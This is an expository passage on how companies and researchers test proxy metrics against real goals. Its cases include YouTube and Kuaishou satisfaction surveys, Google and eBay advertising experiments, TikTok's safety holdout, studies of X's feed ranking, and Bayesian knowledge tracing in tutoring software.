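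Researchers at Google make a similar correction in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) and conclude that the best proxy depends on the size of the test. Noise matters little in a very large test, so the proxy should give more weight to metrics that follow the long-term outcome closely, whereas in a small test it should favour metrics that respond clearly. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (2023), also from Google, searches for proxies that balance these two qualities well. On a large recommendation system, it found proxies that were eight times as sensitive as the long-term metric and consistently moved in the same direction.

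The archive covers only changes that teams made before they started optimising for the new proxy, so the company has to recheck the proxy with new long-term measurements. Spotify often does this by launching a change to 90% of users and keeping 10% on the old version for several weeks, long enough to measure six-week retention. Schultzberg warns that by the time such data arrive, the team may already have received praise for a good quarter and moved on to other work.

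### Asking users whether they are satisfied

YouTube ranked videos by clicks, and then by watch time, before it adopted satisfaction surveys. Ranking by clicks rewarded misleading titles, and in 2012 the company switched to watch time. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at the company, in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021). Managers accepted the fall, even though views had been their headline number.

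People can watch videos for an hour and regret it, so YouTube began to ask viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts watch time as "valued" only if the video gets four or five stars. Most viewers never answer, so the company trains a model on the answers it gets to predict the rest. It checks the predictions against some answers it kept out of the training data.

Those reserved answers can show when a model has stopped predicting the survey well, and because new answers keep arriving, they cover whatever the system now recommends. They do not test whether the survey still measures satisfaction. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), from Google researchers, found that satisfied users are more likely to answer, which can skew the results. If 60% of viewers are satisfied and 3% of them reply, while 1.5% of the dissatisfied do, 75% of the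 answers will be favourable. A change that makes dissatisfied viewers less likely to reply would raise the score without making anyone more satisfied.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually precise figures for the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Its app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the answers "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain". The question appears on about 0.5% of video views, and users click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires, so the company gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views. Collecting the 154,000 answers per group needed to detect a half-point fall in satisfaction would take more than 1.5 billion views per group.

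Users give so few questionnaire answers that clicks and watch time would outweigh them in ordinary training. Li and colleagues therefore give the questionnaire its own small set of adjustable parameters, which behavioural data cannot change. A separate part of the model learns to rank videos that users called satisfying above those they did not, and training then moves the main ranking towards that order.

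They tested the system for seven days on 5.1% of traffic, in two parts of the app.

| Measure | Change in the first part | Change in the second part |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded to others | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

The first two rows are weak evidence of greater satisfaction, because the questionnaire that trained the system also graded it. The model may have found videos that people value more, or videos that make people tap "satisfied". The question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so someone who leaves in disgust after three seconds is never asked. Li and colleagues checked the questionnaire by showing that satisfied answers go with more likes and longer viewing, but the questionnaire adds information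 only when answers differ from behaviour, such as when people watch to the end and wish they had not.

Retention data come from a separate source, and the small rise in retention is encouraging. But the test lasted a week, which is too short to support the paper's conclusion that the gains reflect sustained value to users. Watch time may also rise when viewers regret what they watch. Training on surveys probably brings a ranking closer to what users want than training on clicks alone, but the company then needs a separate survey, with different questions and timing, to check the result.

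### How Google measured users learning to ignore ads

An extra ad on a page raises revenue today, but users who see poor ads may learn to skip all ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, describe how Google measured this learning. An ordinary A/B test mixes the immediate effect of showing different ads with the effect of any change in users' habits.

Their first design separates the two by showing both groups the same ads after the test ends. Suppose one group sees twice as many ads for three months and then returns to the normal number. If it then clicks on 1.9% of ads while the other group clicks on 2.0%, past exposure has made its members 5% less likely to click.

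That design measures learning only at the end. In the second design, Google keeps one group on the new version throughout and each day gives the same version to a fresh group for that day only. Both groups see the new version on the same day, so a difference in their clicking comes from what the first group learned earlier. Repeating the comparison daily shows how that learning develops over months.

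Irrelevant ads and poor landing pages made users less willing to click on later ads, and good ones made them more willing. Hohnhold and colleagues used these results to build a model that predicts the long-term effect from measures available in a short test. Google then gave ad quality more weight in its auction and halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

The cut could pay for itself if users became sufficiently more willing to click on the remaining ads. If halving the ads removed 10% of clicks at first, for example, willingness to click would have to rise by 11% to make up the loss. Hohnhold and colleagues expected the long-term effect on revenue to be positive. They identified users by browser cookies, which people delete, so their measurements probably understate how much users' willingness to click changed.

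This is one of the clearest published cases of a company measuring a delayed harm and then acting on it. The decision was easy, though, because improving users' experience was also expected to increase income. The study measures willingness to click on ads, which matters to Google whether or not users are better off, so it gives little indication of what the company would do if users' interests conflicted with its income.

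### Sales that would have happened anyway

Advertisers struggle to tell which buyers an ad persuaded. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes experiments on this at the online marketplace eBay. eBay had been buying ads that appeared when people searched for its name. It stopped buying them on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engines but continued on Google for comparison. Free search links immediately recovered 99.5% of the lost clicks, because people who had typed "eBay" were going there anyway.

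The second experiment covered ads on other search terms, such as product names. eBay switched these off on Google in about 30% of US regional markets for roughly 60 days, and sales there hardly differed from sales elsewhere. A simple statistical analysis of past spending and sales had implied a return of more than 4,000%, because eBay advertised most when people were most inclined to shop. The estimated return from the experiment was −63%, with a confidence interval from −124% to −3%. The ads did attract new and occasional customers, but eBay spent most of the money on people who bought often without prompting.

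eBay is famous, and a firm that few people know may gain much more from search ads. So may a firm whose rivals advertise on its name. But even firms in eBay's position mostly carried on. Rao and Simonov (2019), in *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, followed bidding before and after the press reported the eBay results. Among firms with no competing ads on their brand name, they estimate that 11% stopped buying such ads. The others may have had good reasons, or the people who ran their advertising may have had little to gain from showing that part of it was useless.

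This problem is worse with social media ads, because the platform chooses viewers partly by how likely they are to buy. The platform can deal with this by running a randomised test, for example with a million people in a test group and a million in a control group that cannot see the ad.

| | People | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Test group, saw the ad | 500,000 | 8,000 |
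| Test group, did not see the ad | 500,000 | 2,500 |

The ad increased purchases among the people who saw it by 6.7%. They made 8,000 purchases and would have made about 7,500 without it, because the whole test group made only 500 more purchases than the control group. Comparing people within the test group suggests an increase of 220%, since those who saw the ad bought 3.2 times as often as those who did not. This figure is much higher because the platform showed the ad to people who were already likely to buy.

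Analysts without a control group try to correct for this by comparing people with similar characteristics. Gordon, Zettelmeyer, Bhargava and Chapsky (2019), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, checked such corrections against 15 randomised experiments at Facebook. In half of the studies, every method's estimate of the percentage increase in purchases was off by a factor of about three. *Close Enough?*, a follow-up by Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, used 663 experiments and more than 5,000 characteristics of each user, far more than an advertiser could obtain. The table gives the median estimated increase in each kind of outcome.

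| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Machine-learning correction | Matching similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Relative to the true effect, the error is largest for purchases, the outcome advertisers care about most. These results come from one company's platforms, but the error arises because the ad auction favours likely buyers, as most online ad auctions do. The results are therefore a strong reason to distrust any estimate of the effect of ads that does not come from an experiment.

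Experiments can be too noisy to show whether an ad is profitable. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 large field experiments, most of which reached millions of people. The typical confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide, so an advertiser often could not tell a large profit from a loss. The small average effect of an ad is hard to detect because a few people spend a great deal and most spend nothing. An informative experiment can easily need ten million people for a week.

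### What platforms now offer advertisers

Meta, Google and TikTok all offer advertisers *lift tests*, which withhold an advertiser's ads from a random control group. In 2025 Google lowered the minimum budget for such tests to about 5,000 dollars by switching to Bayesian statistics, which combine the test's results with prior assumptions. This opens experiments to many smaller advertisers, but Lewis and Rao's arithmetic still applies, and the results of tests with less data depend more on the prior assumptions.

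Platforms let advertisers run an "A/B test" of two ads, but Braun and Schwartz point out in *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong* (2025) that the delivery system may show the two ads to different kinds of people. If one ad gets more clicks, either it is better or the platform found it a better audience. The test can help an advertiser choose which ad to run on that platform, but it does not establish which ad is more persuasive.

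In April 2025, Meta introduced a setting called incremental attribution, which uses models to predict which purchases an ad will cause and delivers ads accordingly. Meta told investors in January 2026 that the setting produced more incremental purchases than its standard one. Optimising for an ad's predicted effect is an improvement on counting every purchase, but the prediction is still a proxy, learned from past experiments on ads that Meta had chosen in a different way. As with satisfaction surveys, a company that uses the better measure as a target needs another way to check the results.

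An advertiser can make that check without the platform's figures by switching off ads in some regions, as eBay did, and counting its own sales. Meta publishes free software, GeoLift, for designing such tests. Google's Meridian, which it opened to everyone in January 2025, estimates the effects of several advertising channels together and lets the advertiser include results from experiments. The advertiser has the authority to act on the results, since it can stop paying for ads, but it may lose sales during the test.

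### The TikTok holdout

In 2021 TikTok changed its recommendation system to break up long runs of videos on distressing subjects. It kept 10% of US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year to learn whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", the tendency of users to keep coming back. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* summarises the Bloomberg investigation that revealed the experiment in August 2026, using a confidential company document from March 2023.

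One account in the holdout belonged to a 16-year-old from New York, who died by suicide in February 2022. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, reports that TikTok had randomly assigned the account to the holdout on 25 January. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos the boy saw in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but did not break its rules, and that almost 10% broke them.

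The document attributes what he saw partly to the test, because the safeguard "did not take effect on this user by design". The experiment does not establish that the safeguard would have saved him, and other protections also failed, since videos that broke the rules should have been off the platform for everybody.

TikTok said that the test was routine and that it had since refined its testing. In a court filing reported in Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), the company confirmed that some users in its tests may continue to receive "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. This argument has some merit, since everyone had the old feed before the launch and any gradual launch leaves some people waiting.

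Holdouts are also valuable for safety features. A safeguard may do nothing or push users towards other harmful videos, and without a comparison group a company could keep a useless one for years. US Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal (2026) accept in their letter to TikTok that testing for effectiveness is common practice. They object that the test included minors and was apparently meant to measure engagement, and they ask what it found about exposure to harmful content.

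That purpose considerably weakens the case for this holdout. According to Carville, the document describes the choice of group size as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact on DAU", meaning daily active users. Engagement was a guardrail metric here. Measuring it could improve TikTok's decision about whether to keep the safeguard only if the company might have withdrawn the safeguard over lost engagement, which would mean it was prepared to trade protection for usage. The senators asked whether it had ever done so.

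TikTok could also have measured daily users with a holdout smaller than 15 million people. If 60% of 150 million users open the app on a given day, a 10% holdout could detect a difference of about 0.04 percentage points between the groups, and a 1% holdout could detect about 0.11 points, both with the usual 80% chance of detection. TikTok kept another 13.5 million people without the safeguard for that extra precision.

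The internal document recommended a holdout of less than 1%, for seven days. A test that short could miss slow changes in behaviour, because Google's work on ads shows that habits can take months to change. But it would suit checking whether the safeguard works, because the number of distressing videos in a row is visible within days. A former leader of one of TikTok's trust and safety teams told Bloomberg that the group used in the test was too large and should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos. He worked there during the test but did not know about it, so he could not object.

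*TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) describes allegations in a lawsuit by New York's attorney general about TikTok's 2023 tests of "Algo Refresh", a tool for resetting recommendations. Thousands of people, including teenagers, allegedly switched it on and got a version that did nothing. TikTok allegedly compared their time on the site and the advertising revenue they generated with the figures for people who had the working tool. According to the lawsuit, an employee objected to the experiment.

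This goes beyond a holdout, because the users had asked for a change and believed they had it. A placebo can separate the effect of a feature from the effect of pressing a button, but these users had no way of knowing they should look for help elsewhere. The lawsuit quotes a TikTok product manager for digital well-being, who wrote that the tool was about transparency and control and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". New York alleges that the company ran the tests anyway, several times. TikTok has broadly denied the state's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features.

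## Independent experiments on social media feeds

Researchers can also test a feed without the company's help. They usually pay users to install a browser extension, a small program that can read and alter the web pages they visit.

In the simplest design, *paired timelines*, the researchers compare two feeds for the same person at the same moment. The extension records the posts the platform's ranking would have shown first. The researchers also collect the newest posts from the accounts the person follows, which a chronological feed would have shown. The person then rates all the posts in random order. Because the same person rates both sets, differences between people, such as how easily they get angry, largely cancel out.

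Paired timelines show what a feed contains and how people immediately react to it. To learn how a feed changes people over weeks, researchers have to assign it at random. X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed ("For You") and a chronological one ("Following"), so researchers can pay users to stay on the feed they are randomly assigned. Researchers can also test rankings that a platform does not offer, using a browser extension that intercepts posts before they are displayed, sends them to the researchers' server and shows them in a new order. This works in a desktop browser but not in a phone app.

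### Twitter's ranking against a chronological feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied paired timelines on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets from each timeline for 806 American users. For each tweet, users said what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

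The tweets that Twitter's ranking chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological timeline. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random tweet from the ranked timeline would be angrier than a random chronological one 63% of the time. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. The ranked tweets were also 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to the other political side and left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about that side.

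Users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the ranked timeline, so the ranking raised this proxy while choosing political tweets that users said they wanted less. The overall gain of 0.06 is very small for a system that Twitter had spent years optimising.

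The results are fairly solid for what they cover. Milli and colleagues preregistered their analysis, and using a language model to label the tweets gave similar results. But their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study covered only one point in time.

### X and its users' values

For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values expressed in posts from the users' feeds. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed.

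They compared these results with each user's own values by rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. Posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. The feed may still have suited its users on balance, because it drew on posts that tended to match their values, but the ranking tended to amplify values that they held less strongly.

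Epstein and colleagues looked for the cause in what users did during the next 24 hours.

| Values compared with the user's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, but X's formula weights them heavily. If all other engagement had been likes, and predicted engagement had matched actual engagement, replies would have accounted for about two-thirds of the total score at the 2023 weights and about 42% at the more recent ones.

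The evidence for this explanation is thin. The engagement data contain 961 events from 149 people, so they can include only about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Their replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats but a slightly positive one for Republicans.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since supported their account. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes his post saying X knew that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". According to Bier, in July 2026 X greatly increased the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts, which cut ragebait (posts that provoke anger) by an order of magnitude. He published no measurements and did not say how long X had known. X evidently had the authority to act, and changing one term in the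 formula may have been enough to reduce ragebait.

### Seven weeks on one feed or the other

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American X users in the summer of 2023 to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 85% said they had mostly or always complied. A browser extension that some of them ran measured compliance at 89%.

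Among the roughly 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties, dislike of the other party and well-being did not change detectably.

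The ranking formula leaves out political opinion, so a shift in opinion is a side effect. The shift does not show that users were dissatisfied, and a company that monitored only satisfaction and return visits would have missed it.

Among the roughly 3,800 participants who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on political views. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because the ranking changes whom people follow. Participants who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, and someone who later returns to a chronological feed still sees their posts. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently from others. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and off, but personality could still explain some of it.

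If Gauthier and colleagues are right, a company that moves a random group of users off a ranking they have used for years could find no effect even if the ranking had a large one. To measure the effect, the company would need to set aside a holdout group before launch that never gets the new ranking.

### The 2020 election studies

Gauthier and colleagues' result helps explain an earlier one. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes up to three months later. Related experiments that removed reshared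 posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also found none.

Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings, according to *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, from UT Austin's Moody College. But Meta could still change the feed, and in early November 2020, while the experiment was running, it made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to push down untrustworthy news. Chhandak Bagchi, Przemek Grabowicz and colleagues later criticised the study, estimating that these changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to Courthouse News. For part of the study, the comparison group was therefore using a feed with less misinformation than usual.

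This weakens the finding that Facebook's ranking showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would. It is less of a problem for the finding on attitudes, which also held on Instagram. The experiment remains good evidence that switching off a ranking for three months has little effect on people's politics, but it cannot show the effects of the years they had already spent using the ranking.

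### Rankings that researchers designed

A chronological feed is a crude alternative, and the fall in time spent suggests that many people prefer a personalised one, so researchers have tried to build better rankings. A team led by William Brady ran an experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets anyone create a feed. The team randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second was chronological. The third reduced the influence of extreme users by ranking toxic posts and posts from very frequent posters lower, and constructive posts higher.

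According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Users of the third feed saw less toxic content than users of the engagement feed and, after the election, enjoyed Bluesky more.

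However, the engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. Large platforms' rankings do raise engagement, so the researchers' imitation was probably a much weaker optimiser. A weak engagement ranking is easier for another feed to match on enjoyment than a strong one. Bluesky's users also lean left, which limits how far the results apply to other networks.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings against those used by Facebook, Reddit and X. Their browser extension changed the feeds on users' own screens for up to six months. The 9,386 participants included a control group that kept the platforms' rankings. One alternative moved constructive posts up and toxic posts down, and another added posts from reliable news sources.

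On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Over recent decades the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year. The effect on the main index of polarisation was only 0.027 standard deviations. It was significant at the 5% level, but the index was one of ten main outcomes, so the result could be a fluke. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a similar effect of about 2 points from a ten-day experiment on X, which makes a fluke less likely.

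The new rankings cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 on X. If X was trying to maximise time on the site, it was not succeeding very well, at least for desktop users. A platform may therefore lose less than one would expect by adopting a ranking that is better for society.

But users reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this difference came from the ranking that added news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. Adding news also reduced polarisation, so the same change helped one plausible goal and harmed another.

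### Why behaviour can mislead

Twitter users spent more time on a feed whose political tweets they wanted less. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this can happen even if a platform cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the user to a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping that someone would take it away.

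In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each post has a probability p of appealing to impulse, in which case the user moves on to the next post without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. A post is worth v to the reflective side, and the time it takes is worth W. After each post, the user still has an interest in staying with probability q. Once that interest has gone, further posts are worth nothing.

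The worthwhile part of a visit lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average. Impulse then carries the user through another p/(1 − p) posts, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. So on average

posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If a visit has negative value, the reflective side chooses not to visit at all. The table uses invented numbers, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

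| Feed | p | q | Posts per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Posts hold interest for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 7 |
| Posts are harder to stop reading | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Posts are harder still to stop reading | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

An A/B test that measured the length of visits would show the same 40% increase in the second and third rows, although one change helped users and the other removed most of the value they got. This user would not visit less often as the value fell from 5 to 1, so the first sign of trouble would be the user quitting. A real platform would get some earlier warning, because users differ and some would quit before others.

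Impulsive appeal can raise the value of a visit, up to a point. Suppose posts that are harder to stop reading are also a little more valuable, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The value of a visit then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero at about 0.9. Visits keep getting longer even as their value falls, which is over-optimisation, and the platform cannot find the peak from the length of visits alone. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a well-meaning outsider who re-ranked posts by what users click on would make the same mistake. Both the platform and the outsider need other information about what users want.

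### Stated preferences as a measure of the goal

Platforms get some of that information from their satisfaction surveys. In the model, a person's reflective side answers surveys, which is a reason to use them even though economists have traditionally distrusted such answers because people may say what sounds good and then do something else.

It also assumes that the reflective side is right, which is debatable. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations fitted to what people actually wanted with recommendations fitted to what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more. After the second kind, they felt they had spent their time better and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A survey question about enjoyment could therefore favour a different feed from a question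 about whether the time was well spent.

How people are asked what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people who described their wishes in an interview preferred the resulting feed to a baseline 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. For others, who used a structured manual procedure, the split was 33% to 28%, which is no clear difference. A company that tried only the manual procedure might conclude that asking people is useless.

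Stated preferences have another fault, which better questions may not remove. Milli and colleagues took the twenty or so tweets that each user had rated and picked the ten that the user most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but it was less partisan mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, apparently because users did not mind it.

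The ratings had only three levels, so many tweets tied. When Milli and colleagues broke the ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell substantially without the extra tilt towards agreeable content. This fix is promising, but it adds the researchers' view of what is good for people to the users' own. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a similar worry about an extension that Epstein's team built to re-rank feeds by users' stated values. Epstein says it could produce feeds that mostly echo personal tastes.

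Keeping ten tweets out of twenty is also very weak optimisation. A ranking that selected for stated preferences as strongly as X's feed selects for engagement might remove the other side's posts altogether, or it might find civil ones that people are glad to read, which were probably scarce among the twenty. Nobody can tell which from this experiment. Stated preferences work better as a check on a ranking than as its only target, and even as a check they mainly reflect what a feed does for the person who answers.

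### What outsiders can measure, and at what cost

Measuring the gap between engagement and one version of the goal was cheap in the Twitter study, even though the platform had hundreds of millions of users. Six people carried out the study, and collecting the data took about two weeks. In their 2023 preprint, Milli and colleagues list only two sources of funding, a research centre at Berkeley and a graduate fellowship for one of them.

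The experiment was cheap partly because it compared the whole ranking with no ranking, which makes a big difference to what people see. If answers are independent, the number needed per group is roughly 16σ²/δ², where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to be detected. Detecting a difference of 0.47 standard deviations therefore takes about 70 answers per group, and a difference of 0.06 takes about 4,400. If a single launch changed satisfaction by 0.01 standard deviations, detecting it would take 160,000. Outsiders can find that a ranking has drifted from the goal, but they can seldom tell which change caused it. The company has the list of launches and can reach far more users.

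Automation is making some of this work even cheaper. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) used AI agents to compare X's For You and Following feeds. It found 80% more toxic content in the For You feed for left-leaning users, and no significant difference between the feeds for right-leaning users. Agents can record what a feed shows, but researchers still have to ask people whether they are glad to have seen it.

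The remaining problem is delay. Unless the law gives them access to a platform's data, outsiders have to recruit users, and X can change its ranking during an experiment without telling anyone. Gauthier and colleagues collected their data in 2023 and published in February 2026. Epstein and colleagues published in August 2026, when their data were almost two years old. By Bier's account, X had changed how it weights replies a month earlier. X could have run the same survey on its own users in a few weeks, while the old weights were still in place.

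## Trials and usage data from mastery-learning software

Researchers have to recruit users and ask them to find out what a feed does to them. Learning software is easier to check because American schools test pupils in maths every year from grade 3 to grade 8, whatever software they use. Between tests, though, the software uses a proxy to determine when each pupil has learned enough.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

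The best-known way to calculate that proxy is *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which the psychologists Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed for a tutor that taught programming. Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, describe an early version, and a longer paper of 1995 made the method standard. It assumes that a pupil either knows a skill or does not, and that nobody forgets a skill once they have learned it. Each skill has four parameters:

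- the probability that the pupil knows the skill before the first exercise
- t, the probability of learning the skill from one exercise
- s, the probability of a slip, meaning a wrong answer from a pupil who knows the skill
- g, the probability of a right guess from a pupil who does not

Let p be the current estimate that the pupil knows the skill. Bayes' rule changes it to

after a right answer: p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

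after a wrong answer: ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

The software then allows for the chance, t, that the exercise taught the pupil something. If q is the estimate from the first step, the new estimate is q + (1 − q)t.

*BEAGLE* (2026), which uses the method to simulate students, takes standard values from earlier work: a starting estimate of 0.10, t = 0.25, s = 0.05 and g = 0.20. For a pupil who answers right, then wrong, then right, these values give the following estimates.

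| Answer | Estimate before | After Bayes' rule | After allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Wrong | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Right | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Corbett and Anderson set the mastery threshold at 0.95, and many later systems use the same value. This pupil's estimate is still below 0.95 after three exercises, so the software sets a fourth. A right answer raises the estimate to 0.951, and the software moves on to the next skill. A pupil who gets the first three exercises right has an estimate of 0.98 and moves on without a fourth.

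Part of the estimate comes from the assumption that pupils learn from practice. If the pupil gets the first exercise wrong, the estimate still rises from 0.10 to 0.26. Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, derives the level at which the estimate settles if wrong answers continue. With these values it is 0.27, so a pupil could get a hundred exercises in a row wrong and still have an estimate more than twice the starting value.

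### How a wrong guessing parameter declares mastery too early

Suppose that the exercises offer only two possible answers, so that the true value of g is 0.5, but the software still uses 0.2.

| Right answers in a row | Software's estimate (g = 0.2) | Correct estimate (g = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 4 | Pupil has moved on | 0.93 |
| 5 | Pupil has moved on | 0.97 |

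The software moves pupils on after three right answers, when it should wait for five. Its estimate implies that about 1 in 45 of the pupils it moves on lacks the skill, but the true figure is about 1 in 6. With these parameters, three right answers in a row always passes, so pupils who are not learning at all will also pass eventually. Someone who guesses between two answers has a 51% chance of getting three in a row right within ten exercises.

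Engineers can easily get g wrong if they fit the model to class averages. Beck and Chang (2007) pointed out in *Identifiability* that quite different parameters can predict the same average performance. In Van de Sande's example, 53% of a class answer the first exercise correctly. Perhaps 56% of them knew the skill and nobody guesses successfully, or perhaps 36% knew it and the others guess right 30% of the time. Both versions predict the same class average on every later exercise. But after one right answer, a pupil is certain to know the skill under the first version and has a 64% chance of knowing it under the second.

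Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, dispute that this is a fault of the model, and Van de Sande's analysis supports them. The order of an individual pupil's right and wrong answers is enough to tell the two versions apart. A developer can therefore avoid this error by fitting the model to individual pupils' sequences of answers.

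A harder problem is that students differ, while the usual model gives everyone the same four parameters. Corbett and Anderson noticed this when they followed 25 students through a programming course. The students did 40 required exercises and then between 1 and 49 extra ones, until the software estimated at least a 0.95 probability that they knew each skill. Students who needed more extra exercises did worse on the later quiz (a correlation of −0.44), whereas accurate estimates should have led to similar scores regardless of how many exercises students needed. In an earlier group, the correlation was −0.52.

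Corbett and Anderson suspected that the shared parameters underestimated strong students, who would then practise too much, and overestimated weak ones, who would practise too little despite doing more exercises. They also mentioned other explanations, such as different study habits before the quiz. The estimates all lay between 0.95 and 1 by the end, so nobody could have found the problem from them alone.

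### Gaming the system

Pupils can also advance through the software without trying to learn. Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, studied 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 using Cognitive Tutor, a maths program that grew out of the Carnegie Mellon research. Observers watched one pupil at a time for 20 seconds, out of the corner of an eye, and recorded what the pupil was doing. They defined *gaming the system* as rapidly trying one answer after another or asking for hints until the program gave the solution.

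Researchers saw 24% of the pupils gaming the system at least once, although gaming took up only 3% of the time. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* reports that 10% to 40% of pupils sometimes do it, across several systems.

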